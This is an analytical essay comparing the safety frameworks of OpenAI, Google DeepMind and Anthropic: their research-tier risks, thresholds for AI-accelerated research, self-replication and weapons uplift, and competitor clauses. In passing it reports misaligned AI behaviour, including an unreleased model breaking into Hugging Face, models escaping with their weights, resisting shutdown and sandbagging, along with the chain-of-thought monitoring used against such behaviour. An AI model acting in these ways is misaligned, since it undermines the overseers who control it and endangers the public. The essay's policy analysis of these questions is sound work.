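OpenAI's tier is hard to classify because several entries use the word "require", but their heading, "potential response", suggests that OpenAI may choose to do something else. There is less doubt about cybersecurity, because OpenAI separately calls for safeguards against misalignment in its table of Tracked Categories before a model with High cyber capability goes into large-scale internal use.

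### Immature science or weaker commitments?

A lab can use a research tier to record honestly what it doesn't know, or as a convenient place to put risks that used to carry commitments. OpenAI's list gives some support to the more suspicious reading, because three of its five categories were once part of categories that could block a release under the beta. Long-range Autonomy and self-replication came from "model autonomy", and nuclear and radiological weapons came from the CBRN category.

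The nuclear and radiological category shows the change from the beta to version 2 most clearly. Under the beta, OpenAI would have graded a model high if it gave someone with basic training in physics enough help to build a radiological weapon, and would have kept it from release until safeguards brought the grade down to medium. Under version 2, OpenAI suggests heightening safeguards and considering further actions in consultation with the US government, but doesn't say what level of help would trigger this response or that the release has to wait.

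OpenAI gave substantial reasons for the change. Much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so a company without access to it can't fully study the risk. Building one also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI said it would still train its models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons and test whether they did.

These reasons are stronger for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so its builder needs neither fissile material nor a secret warhead design. OpenAI calls the radiological risk "related but distinct" and gives priority to nuclear weapons because they would probably do much more harm. This difference in harm explains why OpenAI would study nuclear weapons first, but not why it should drop the threshold for radiological ones.

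OpenAI also knew about some of these difficulties in 2023. Its Preparedness Framework (Beta) noted that biological and chemical weapons have less demanding material requirements, but kept them in the same category as nuclear and radiological weapons. The sample Scorecard's comparison of people working with and without GPT included nuclear and radiological specialists.

Google promoted nuclear, radiological and chemical risks to a full risk domain ten weeks before OpenAI moved the first two into its research tier. This seems to show that a lab could set a threshold for them, but Google's was very general. A single sentence about helping a poorly resourced attacker cause mass casualties covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its example was a self-replicating agent, and a test built around that example would provide little information about nuclear weapons.

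OpenAI had good reason to doubt its ability to measure nuclear risk, but on balance that doubt doesn't justify removing the bar on release. It could have kept the old rule as a precaution while it worked on a better test. OpenAI might reply that a rule nobody can apply gives no real protection. If so, removing the rule reduced protection less than it appears to. For sandbagging, the more charitable reading is the more convincing one, because OpenAI had no separate sandbagging threshold to remove.

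Anthropic listed cybersecurity as a risk to study, while OpenAI and Google both had thresholds for it by October 2024. OpenAI called its levels "speculative", and Google called its analysis preliminary. Anthropic was unwilling to commit to safeguards on such a tentative basis. The science available to all three companies was much the same, so the difference depended largely on how willing each was to use a rough threshold.

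### What happened to the listed risks

Google's first list led within nine months to a full threshold for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and a separate section on misalignment. Progress on misalignment was less steady after that.

iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that version 3.0 took Google's approach to misalignment "beyond exploratory measures". But in the framework itself, Google still called its misalignment levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only". It set no criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable and no security requirements.

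Some of the wording also became weaker. In February 2025, Google said it believed monitoring a model's reasoning was an effective safeguard at Level 1. By September, it called monitoring "one possible mitigation" that it might use in high-stakes internal deployments. Google also removed the passage on safety cases and control evaluations from the misalignment section.

The section on AI research had the stronger rules. If a model reaches one of the research thresholds, a governance body has to approve a safety case that takes account of possible misalignment before Google releases the model or uses it internally on a large scale. iTnews probably had these rules in mind, but they don't cover a misaligned model that falls short of the thresholds.

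Google also used the word "exploratory" for harmful manipulation, a new risk in version 3.0, but attached much stronger measures to it. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. Google recommended a security level for models that reach it and applied the same safety case process as for other kinds of misuse. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind representative as saying that the company had "developed a new suite of evaluations" for this risk. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier.

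In version 3.1, Google put misalignment and AI research in the same section. None of that version's five Critical Capability Levels covers only misalignment, which suggests Google did not turn its two illustrative levels into full thresholds.

Cyber operations, the one capability Anthropic had formally listed for study, never became a full threshold either. The main changes to its policy in 2025 concerned weapons, AI research and insider theft, and none of the four thresholds in its current policy is for cyber operations. One of the four covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had no separate threshold for misalignment in 2024, although it expected to require a strong argument about misaligned goals for any model that reached its AI research threshold.

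OpenAI has not promoted any of its five Research Categories, because version 2 is still in force, but events have strengthened the case for doing so. One of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, in an incident that closely resembles the cyberattack OpenAI gave as an example of Long-range Autonomy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the incident as one of two developments that underscored the growing risks. The company responded partly by expanding its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the safeguard Google had described in its exploratory section. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

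When Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it also met the condition for a misalignment Safeguards Report. OpenAI's public post announcing this has separate sections on cyber abuse and on alignment and monitoring. OpenAI therefore considered both kinds of danger, as its Research Categories suggest it should, but its framework doesn't require it to publish the report itself.

### Did the labs borrow the research tier?

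OpenAI, which published its Research Categories six months after Anthropic's list, is the most likely borrower. It had read the policy that contained the list, since it credits that policy for its two kinds of report, and it may have taken other ideas from it. But OpenAI names no source for the Research Categories, and the two descriptions share no distinctive wording.

The contents of the two lists don't match either. Anthropic listed only cyber operations, which OpenAI already tracked with full thresholds, and OpenAI listed five other categories. At most, OpenAI borrowed the idea of having such a list. It could also have developed that idea from its own search for unknown unknowns, since in both versions of its framework the Safety Advisory Group reviews new evidence and can recommend changes.

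Google's deceptive alignment section is closer in content to OpenAI's list, especially to Undermining Safeguards. However, OpenAI was already testing for deception in 2023, as part of its persuasion category. It also wanted dependable evidence that a model at the critical level would not start dangerous tasks without instructions. Google thanked METR, Apollo Research and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, for their input on version 2.0, so outside researchers could have brought the same concerns to several labs.

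Anthropic says it based its thresholds and its cyber entry partly on conversations with other companies at the Frontier Model Forum. Such private conversations could explain why, within about six months, all three labs listed risks to study without binding safeguards, but there is no record of who persuaded whom.

The only evidence that any of the three labs borrowed the research tier from another is the order in which they introduced it. The only textual match is in Meta's 2026 framework, which repeats OpenAI's description of such risks.

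## Why did the lists of dangerous capabilities grow alike?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also recently dropped their thresholds for self-replication, one of the risks in OpenAI's research tier. Over roughly the same period, all three labs set a separate threshold for AI research. They had worried from the beginning about novices using a model to make biological or chemical weapons. By April 2025 the three lists had much more in common than a year earlier.

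Shared headings are poor evidence of borrowing, so it is more useful to compare the thresholds under them. To set a threshold, a lab has to choose what to measure and which year to compare it with, and two labs working separately are unlikely to make all the same choices.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A model that can do AI research could help its developer build a stronger model, which could then do the research faster. OpenAI included this danger in the 2023 beta of its framework, under model autonomy. It would grade a model "high" if the model could complete open-ended machine-learning tasks in the company's own code that brought self-improvement significantly closer. The grade would be "critical" if the model could do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. OpenAI feared that such a model could set off an "intelligence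 explosion". The critical grade also covered models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, or escape with their own weights.

OpenAI published its concern about models doing AI research before Google did, but listed it under model autonomy. In May 2024, Google became the first of the three to make AI research a separate domain. Anthropic added a threshold for it that October, and OpenAI separated it from model autonomy in April 2025.

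The labs gave different reasons for worrying about automated AI research. In 2024 Google treated it as a misuse risk, because a badly managed model could help malicious actors build advanced systems of their own. Anthropic thought that progress might become too fast and unpredictable for it to assess the new risks. It also saw automated AI research as a possible early sign that models could automate research in other fields. OpenAI described an acceleration that would be hard to track and could threaten human control of the system.

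Google moved closer to Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, when it took AI research out of its section on misuse and listed the danger to human control first among its reasons. The other two may have taken the AI research heading from Google, but they didn't adopt Google's original argument for it.

The labs also measured the danger differently:

| Framework | Measure of speed | Measure of automation |
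|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | None | The model does AI research with full autonomy. |
| Google, May 2024 | Algorithmic progress at a leading lab becomes, for example, 3x as fast. | The model automates the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress happen in one year. | The model does all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. |
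| Google, February 2025 | AI progress becomes, for example, 2x as fast as in 2020–2024. | The model automates the whole research process at a competitive cost. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | A new generation of models takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. | The model is a superhuman research scientist. |

From May 2024, every version in the table pairs a measure of speed with a measure of automation. Google introduced them as two separate levels. Anthropic initially combined them in one threshold that either measure was enough to meet, and OpenAI did the same at its Critical level. OpenAI calls the superhuman scientist a "leading indicator" and the shorter development time a "lagging indicator", since a lab can test a model's skill before the effects appear in the lab's progress.

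The pairing could have spread from Google, but labs could also have arrived at it independently, because a lab that wants to know whether AI is speeding up research can look at what the model does or at how fast the research is going.

### Why 35x becomes 1,000x

Anthropic measures the speed of progress by growth in effective compute, which it estimates at 35-fold a year. At double that speed, two years of progress would fit into one, and effective compute would grow about 1,000-fold in that year.

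Effective compute compounds, so at the old rate it reaches 35 times its starting level after one year and 35 × 35, or 1,225 times, after two. Anthropic rounds this to about 1,000. A threshold of 70, or double 35, would be too low, because effective compute grows 70-fold in only about 1.2 years at the old rate. A lab that achieved this in one year would be moving about a fifth faster, not twice as fast.

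Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 also confused readers with the phrase "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". When Anthropic published version 3.1, it explained that readers could have taken this to mean either that AI capabilities advanced twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic now specifies the first meaning and notes that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. A team that writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish its experiments.

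That difference matters when comparing Anthropic's threshold with OpenAI's lower one. A model reaches High in OpenAI's framework if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This threshold measures how much a model helps researchers, not how fast research progresses, so a model could reach High well before progress doubled.

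OpenAI's Critical threshold does measure speed, but it requires a much larger speedup than Anthropic's. OpenAI gives the example of completing a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in four weeks, which implies that the step took about 20 weeks in 2024. A lab working at the four-week pace would make five years of progress in one year, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires two years of progress in one. OpenAI's measure also shares no number or unit with Anthropic's or Google's, so there is no sign that OpenAI copied it.

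### Did Google's move to 2x follow Anthropic?

Google's revision is more likely to have been borrowed. Sixteen weeks after Anthropic set its threshold at double the usual rate, Google changed its own threshold from 3x to 2x. Both companies now measured AI progress as a whole and compared it with progress in a period ending in 2024. Google also cited Anthropic's policy, though only as general background.

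But two is the most obvious number for a substantial acceleration, and Google offered it only as an example. Google started its comparison period in 2020 instead of 2018 and didn't express the threshold in effective compute. It also gave no reason for the change.

The change is also smaller than it looks, because the old figure applied only to algorithms. Better algorithms contribute a factor of 2.8 to Anthropic's 35x a year. If only algorithms improved three times as fast, that factor would be 2.8³, or about 22. With the same 4.2x from computation and 3x from improvements after training, total growth would be about 277x a year, or about 1.6 years of progress at the old rate. If improvements after training also count as algorithmic progress, the total is about 2,500x, or roughly 2.2 years of progress at the old rate.

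On these figures, Google's thresholds of 3x for algorithms and 2x for AI progress as a whole are about equivalent, so Google may have just restated its own threshold in broader terms. Anthropic could also have started from Google's 3x in October 2024, though nothing in its text suggests this. The evidence that Google followed Anthropic on the 2x is therefore little more than the order of publication.

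The two companies' measures have since diverged. In September 2025, Google replaced the 2x with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also changed the condition from a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development to one that "has been used" that way. Google therefore no longer has to act on the ability alone under this threshold, though it still sets alert thresholds to give advance notice. It says it may judge the acceleration from its own progress instead of test scores, because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into this kind of research than it does. That evidence may well be more realistic, but outsiders have little chance of checking it.

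Anthropic kept its figure but made the test more demanding. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the increase, so Anthropic wouldn't count a doubling that came from hiring more people or buying more computers. The automation measure is also harder to meet. In 2024, a model that could replace one entry-level researcher would have met it. Now Anthropic's models must be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.

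### Self-replication loses its place

Anthropic's first policy had two triggers for ASL-3, a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse and early signs of self-replication. Anthropic developed the self-replication tests in consultation with Paul Christiano and METR's predecessor at ARC. They covered basic skills for gathering resources and surviving in the real world, assuming no human would intervene to stop the model. Anthropic set the trigger at a 50% success rate across the tasks.

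*Responsible Scaling*, in which the AI policy think tank IAPS compares company policies with government guidance, describes how Anthropic applied this to Claude 3. A model crossed the line if it passed at least half of the tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. With ten tasks, a model that succeeded at five of them once in every ten attempts and never at the others would cross the line despite failing 95% of the time. Such a low bar makes sense as an early warning, but IAPS points out that it is hard to say what crossing it means for the risk to society.

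OpenAI set a much higher threshold in its beta framework, which reserved the critical grade for a model that could survive and replicate profitably "in the wild" with minimal instructions. Google's first framework had a similar threshold, for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google warned that the risks could be large and hard to predict, and that this activity might be especially difficult to contain if well-equipped people supported it.

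All three labs then gave up these thresholds within six months, between 15 October 2024 and 15 April 2025.

Anthropic was the first to replace its threshold for self-replication. It said it had originally set the threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and it now believed that the abilities it had first considered did not require ASL-3 safeguards. The replacement was a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic saw this as a step towards both self-replication and automated AI research. A model that reached the checkpoint would not automatically need stronger safeguards, but Anthropic would test it further, define the required safeguards in more detail and aim to have its ASL-3 security in place or nearly so.

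Google removed its autonomy domain in February 2025. It explained in a footnote that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. It thought ordinary deployment safeguards and security at the second level of RAND's scale would be enough to deal with people who deliberately misused such a model. It recommended the same security level for its weapons and cyber thresholds, so it had not dismissed the risk of theft. But Google had moved the autonomy risk from a domain with a threshold to an exploratory section with few firm obligations.

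OpenAI made self-replication a Research Category because it thought the ways self-replication could cause harm were not yet well enough understood. It also narrowed the definition to cases where the model's illegal acts add up to severe harm and the model doesn't rely on abilities that OpenAI already tracks elsewhere. For example, a model that spread by breaking into well-defended servers might fall under cybersecurity instead. In response to the risk, OpenAI suggests converting it into a Tracked Category, which it doesn't propose for any of the other four Research Categories.

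The labs' reasons overlap only in part. Anthropic and Google both concluded that the ability, as they had first defined it, didn't justify stronger safeguards. Google also said it had found a better place for the most serious cases. OpenAI called the risk immature but did not call it small. These differences are weak evidence against copying, since a lab that followed a competitor's decision would still write its own explanation.

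The labs may all have changed their minds because they were gaining experience with tests that were hard to connect to actual harm, and because models were getting better at long tasks. The labs also shared an incentive, although none of them mentions it. A threshold that models might soon cross would oblige a lab to pay for safeguards it wasn't sure it needed. Either explanation could account for three similar decisions in six months, and the only evidence that Google or OpenAI followed Anthropic is that Anthropic acted first.

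### Help for novices with weapons

All three labs have a threshold for models that help people with little expertise make weapons capable of mass harm. To decide whether a model provides such help, a lab has to say what those people could have done without the model.

| Framework | Who receives the help | What the lab compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | At first, mainly attackers without state backing | Resources such as search engines and textbooks |
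| OpenAI, December 2023 | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field | Existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines |
| Google, May 2024 | A non-expert | "Other means" |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | People with a basic technical background, funding and up to a year | Online resources at the level of 2023 |
| Google, February 2025 | Someone with few resources | The same work without generative AI |
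| OpenAI, April 2025 | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |

The choice of baseline can determine how dangerous a new model appears. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous project with a search engine, 5% with the best chatbots of 2023, 19% with competitors' current models and 20% with the new model. The new model adds 18 percentage points over the search engine and 15 over the 2023 chatbots. It adds only one point over its current competitors, so by that comparison it looks almost harmless.

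In 2023 Anthropic became the first of the three labs to say explicitly that it would not count other companies' language models as part of the baseline, because this could lead to a "race to the bottom". IAPS also recommended measuring risk above a baseline without AI. Its example of a threshold was a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that AI caused and that could not have happened otherwise. OpenAI and Google could therefore have taken the general principle from Anthropic or outside analysts, or developed it themselves.

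The different baseline years are evidence against copying. The year is one of the easiest parts of a definition to copy, and a lab that had accepted the rest would gain no obvious advantage by changing it. OpenAI chose 2021, before it released ChatGPT, while Anthropic chose 2023, when it published its first policy. In 2024, Anthropic didn't say whether the "online resources" in its baseline included the chatbots of 2023. Its current threshold for novel weapons is clearer, because it makes the comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If the earlier baseline is read the same way, it includes some help from AI that both OpenAI and Google would exclude.

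Changes in Google's baselines also suggest that it was working them out for itself. Google measured help with weapons against a world without generative AI, but in the same document it measured help with major cyberattacks against the AI technology of 2024. It did not apply the stricter baseline to all its misuse thresholds until September 2025, according to version 3.0 of its framework.

There is one small similarity in the wording. OpenAI's beta described people with "basic training in a relevant field", Anthropic later wrote of "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI then changed its own phrase to "a basic relevant technical background". OpenAI certainly had access to Anthropic's policy, since its footnote about the two kinds of report links to version 2.1. But both the idea and the words are ordinary, and OpenAI had defined almost the same group of people before Anthropic did, so it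 borrowed at most the phrasing.

The labs agreed less about models that help experts create new biological threats. OpenAI's beta framework and Google's first framework both covered them. OpenAI kept a version of this threshold at its Critical level, but Google dropped it in February 2025 and left only the threshold for people with few resources. Anthropic now has a separate threshold for novel weapons. If the labs had been copying one another's lists, they could easily have kept this item in common.

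A shared understanding of the threat better explains the novice threshold. Many people would like to cause mass harm but lack the skill, so a model that supplies the skill is an obvious concern. The labs also share research on such threats through the Frontier Model Forum, which could make their definitions more alike without any lab copying another's framework.

### Persuasion out, manipulation in

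The labs sometimes moved in different directions. Only OpenAI had a category for persuasion in 2023. Its beta framework rated a model "high" if it could create content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections, and "critical" if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2024 policy.

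OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025 because it did not meet the framework's new criteria. These included a threshold for severe harm, set at killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and a manipulated election might do enormous harm without reaching it. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It still forbade customers to use its products to manipulate political views and still investigated influence operations, but a model's persuasive ability could no longer block its release under the framework.

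Five months later, Google added harmful manipulation to its framework. The framework's opening footnote links to OpenAI's announcement of the April update, so Google knew of OpenAI's latest framework when it made the opposite decision. OpenAI had graded how persuasive a model's content was, whereas Google looks at how a model affects people over the course of their interactions with it. If Google had an outside source for this domain, it was probably not OpenAI's abandoned category.

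Google nevertheless shared part of OpenAI's assessment of the risk. It expected harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thought society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Under OpenAI's criteria, which require harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy, those would be reasons to exclude manipulation. Google used them only to argue against expensive security for the model's weights, and kept its manipulation threshold.

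## Who first tied safeguards to what competitors do?

Anthropic was the first of the three labs to publish a competitor clause, a provision that lets a lab's safeguards depend on what other developers do. These clauses cover the case where a lab keeps strict safeguards but a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weak ones. Anthropic put its clause in a footnote in October 2024. Google DeepMind published a looser one in February 2025, and OpenAI published one similar to Anthropic's that April. OpenAI's clause is commonly thought to be the first, and it is the most prominent of the three, with its own numbered section headed "Marginal risk".

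### From an emergency exception to a numbered section

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, already contained an exception for emergencies. IAPS describes it as a narrow case about Anthropic's response to a bad actor scaling dangerously fast, and notes that it was the only place the policy mentioned communicating with governments. This exception was a forerunner of the competitor clause but covered much less, because a commercial rival with somewhat weaker safeguards would be hard to describe as a bad actor.

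A week after that policy took effect, METR wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. But it expected voluntary commitments, which cover only the labs that make them, to be insufficient.

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the idea to any frontier developer. Footnote 18 of RSP 2.0 covers the case where another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

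The footnote is in Anthropic's rules for changing the policy. Under those rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic updated the public text before the changes took effect. A decision to lower the safeguards would presumably have followed the same steps, so outsiders would have learned of it.

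Google's version came sixteen weeks later, in the introduction to FSF 2.0. Google called the safety of frontier AI a "global public good", one that benefits everyone, whoever provides it. It argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all developers of equally dangerous models apply them. For example, guarding one lab's weights does little good if thieves can steal a similar model from another lab. Google therefore said that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

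OpenAI published its clause ten weeks after that. It applies if a rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that this could raise the risk of severe harm everywhere and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". OpenAI could then adjust its own requirements in the same area of capability, but only under conditions that neither of the other labs had set.

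### How the clauses differ

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world. | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols. | Another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. |
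| Proof required | No stated standard | No stated standard | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. |
| Limit on how far safeguards may fall | None | None | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer. |
| Duty to tell the public | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk and makes a case for regulation to the US government. | None | OpenAI announces the adjustment and shares information to show that it is still more protective. |

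Anthropic could act on a forecast of what a rival will do, whereas OpenAI has to wait until the rival has done it. Waiting is safer, because a rival that seems about to cross a threshold may delay its model or add safeguards at the last moment. But OpenAI's standard of proof is hard to meet. OpenAI can test a model that a competitor sells to the public, though it may know little about how the competitor monitors it. If the competitor uses the model only internally, OpenAI would depend largely on what the competitor chose to disclose.

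Google's clause is the vaguest. It applies to the framework's protocols in general and can take effect even if no rival has built a dangerous model. But Google didn't promise to use it, and "may depend" could be read as a warning to other companies as much as a plan.

Only Anthropic promised to work towards ending the situation that would justify lower safeguards. OpenAI says in its change log that its approach includes "reinforcing responsible practices across the industry", but the only step towards this in the clause is sharing information about OpenAI's own safeguards.

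OpenAI also takes competitors into account in a less conspicuous way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group looks at other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and at any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. None of the conditions in the "Marginal risk" section applies here. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's own seem sufficient without any formal adjustment, and OpenAI would have to mention the comparison only if the decision to deploy had depended on it.

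### The argument from marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one lab's model adds to the existing risk from other models and tools. Suppose 100 people a year try to get an AI model to help them build a weapon, and lab B has a model that could help them. Strong safeguards would stop 90 of them, while weaker, cheaper ones would stop 50. If B has the only such model, weakening the safeguards lets 40 more people get help.

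Now suppose lab A has already released an equally capable model with no safeguards. All 100 people can use A's model, so they all get help whatever B does. B's strong safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate customers, but they no longer prevent anything. On these assumptions, B's marginal risk is zero, and the argument for relaxing its safeguards is sound.

It depends heavily on everyone being able to switch to A. Some people may not know that A's model is less protected, may lack the hardware to run it, or may live in a country where A doesn't offer its service. If 30 of the 100 can use only B's model, three of them get through strong safeguards at B and 15 get through weak ones. Weakening B's safeguards then raises the total from 73 to 85, so they still matter a good deal even though A has none.

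The argument also weakens if A has some safeguards. Suppose everyone can use both models, and A stops half of them, or 50 people, who then try B. If B stops 90% of those, five get through, for a total of 55 across both models. If B relaxes its safeguards and stops only 60%, 20 get through and the total rises to 70. B is still more protective than A, but 15 more people a year get the help they wanted.

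These figures assume that the people A stops are as good at getting past B's safeguards as anyone else. They are probably less skilled, so the real increase would be smaller. Still, the example shows why OpenAI needs both of its limits. B could truthfully claim to be more protective than A, but OpenAI's separate condition on overall risk would rule out the change.

The case for lowering safeguards is strongest when a rival has published its model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. If the rival only sells access, it may fix its safeguards a month later, and the reason for lowering one's own disappears. Neither Anthropic's footnote nor OpenAI's clause requires the company to restore its original safeguards when that happens.

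The argument also works much better for misuse than for models that act against their developers. A terrorist who can use A's model may not need B's. But if B's model sabotages its developers' work, that is no less harmful because A's model exists.

### Can the labs lower one another's safeguards?

Suppose lab A stops half of the 100 people, and labs B, C and D each stop 90% of those who try their models. Anyone stopped by one lab moves on to the next. About 64 of the 100 get help from one of the labs.

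B now cites A and relaxes its safeguards until it stops 60%, and C and D later do the same. All three are still more protective than A, but the number of people who get help rises to about 89. B's change adds 12, C's adds eight and D's adds five. Each lab has a better excuse than the one before, because earlier changes have already raised the risk it compares itself with. D could plausibly say that adding five people to 84 is not a meaningful increase, although the three changes together add 25.

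In this example the labs converge on a level just above the weakest. If every lab measures accurately, the rule that each must remain more protective than its rival keeps them from sinking any lower. But labs may overrate their own safeguards, because they know about their own hidden layers of monitoring and can only guess at a competitor's. Suppose each lab aims to stop ten percentage points more people than the last lab to move, but overestimates its own performance by 15 points. B would then actually stop 45%, C 40% and D 35%, even though all three had tried to follow the rule.

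Without a lower limit, this could happen even with perfect measurements. Two labs with clauses like Anthropic's footnote could take turns citing each other, and the wording would not stop them from lowering their safeguards each time. Anthropic's promise to seek regulation might end the process, but only if the government acted. OpenAI's rule is better designed, particularly because OpenAI must share information supporting its claim to be more protective, so other labs and researchers have a chance to find mistakes.

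### The charge of a race to the bottom

The most common objection to such clauses is that they encourage a race to the bottom. Under these clauses, each lab judges for itself whether its competitors are careless, and it has a commercial reason to think they are. The commentary *Meta Frontier AI Framework* raises a related worry, that Meta's policy contains a loophole.

The labs take the objection seriously enough to use the same phrase. OpenAI says its reason for staying more protective than the rival is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". This answers the fear that labs will undercut one another, but not the fear that they will all gradually weaken their safeguards towards the level of the least careful company.

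Anthropic replied more directly in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others continued without strong ones. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Critics of competitor clauses also worry that the weakest developer will set the standard, but they conclude that a careful lab should keep its commitments whatever its competitors do. Anthropic concludes that a lab may become irrelevant if it is the only one to do so.

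Anthropic's reply is strongest as an argument against pausing. A lab that stops developing models for a year may well lose its customers, its best researchers and its influence on policy. The argument is much weaker against safeguards that a lab can add while it keeps working, such as filters that block dangerous answers. These are a burden, but they are unlikely to drive a leading company out of the field. A clause that let a lab continue its work while keeping its safeguards at full strength would meet most of Anthropic's concern, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's original clauses both allowed more than that.

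### Google's new wording in 2025

Google removed the words "may depend" when it released version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. It still said that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, but it no longer said that its own adoption of them was conditional. Anyone who read only the introduction would think that Google had strengthened its commitment.

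At the same time, Google added the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models to its ordinary criteria for accepting misuse risks. Google writes that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Staff can make the same comparison in the safety case for a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, for example when a competitor's model at the same level has less effective safeguards than Google's.

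Google also changed when it might lower its recommended security. Version 2.0 gave the example of a model whose capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of other widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 drops the condition about severe risks and instead requires that the other models have weaker security, because Google sees limited benefit in protecting its own weights well if similar ones are easier to steal elsewhere.

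The earlier test gave Google some reason to think the capabilities were less dangerous than it had feared. Under the later test, Google can conclude that its own protection would make little difference even if the capabilities are as dangerous as it feared. This is a purer form of the marginal-risk argument. Google does set a loose lower limit by giving security that matches or exceeds that of comparable models as an example of adequate protection, though it is only an example.

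Google does not include the comparison with competitors among the factors it lists for release safeguards on models that reach its AI research thresholds. It doesn't explain the omission, but the omission makes sense because those thresholds also concern the loss of human control, and another company's careless release would not make Google's own model easier to control.

So Google replaced an open-ended warning about its whole framework with specific provisions that are more likely to affect a decision. It still did not promise to tell the public when it relies on them.

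### Anthropic separates its plans from its advice

Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026 to address the same problem, putting its own plans and its recommendations for the industry in separate columns. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic presents this as a break with its earlier policy, which it says promised to reduce the risk from its own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That describes the main text of RSP 2.0 but leaves out footnote 18, which the change log does not list as removed in 2025. The footnote was an exception Anthropic might use if a rival behaved dangerously, while the new policy applies the reasoning from the start.

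Anthropic's own plans come closest to its industry-wide recommendations for the threats it already knows how to handle. It expects to keep meeting those recommendations on known types of chemical and biological weapons, and on misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, though it doesn't guarantee this. It states no such expectation for novel weapons, where it plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses but recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, at which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to succeed.

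Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing the risks of automated research but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about how safe such advanced AI will be. Its recommendations include security against the strongest attackers that are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime, probably at the fourth level of RAND's scale. Companies in the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another, so cooperation would make strong security somewhat cheaper for everyone.

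An appendix sets out three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates an obligation for Anthropic:

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic must do | Whether it must delay its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead. | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
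| Competitors are careful. | Strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a better safeguard. | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it costs the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

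In 2024, Anthropic treated competitors' actions only as a possible reason to lower its safeguards. All three commitments in the appendix would raise them or keep them high. The last is particularly useful because it does not depend on the whole industry. If one rival develops a better filter at a reasonable cost, Anthropic has to try to match it, even if every other company is careless.

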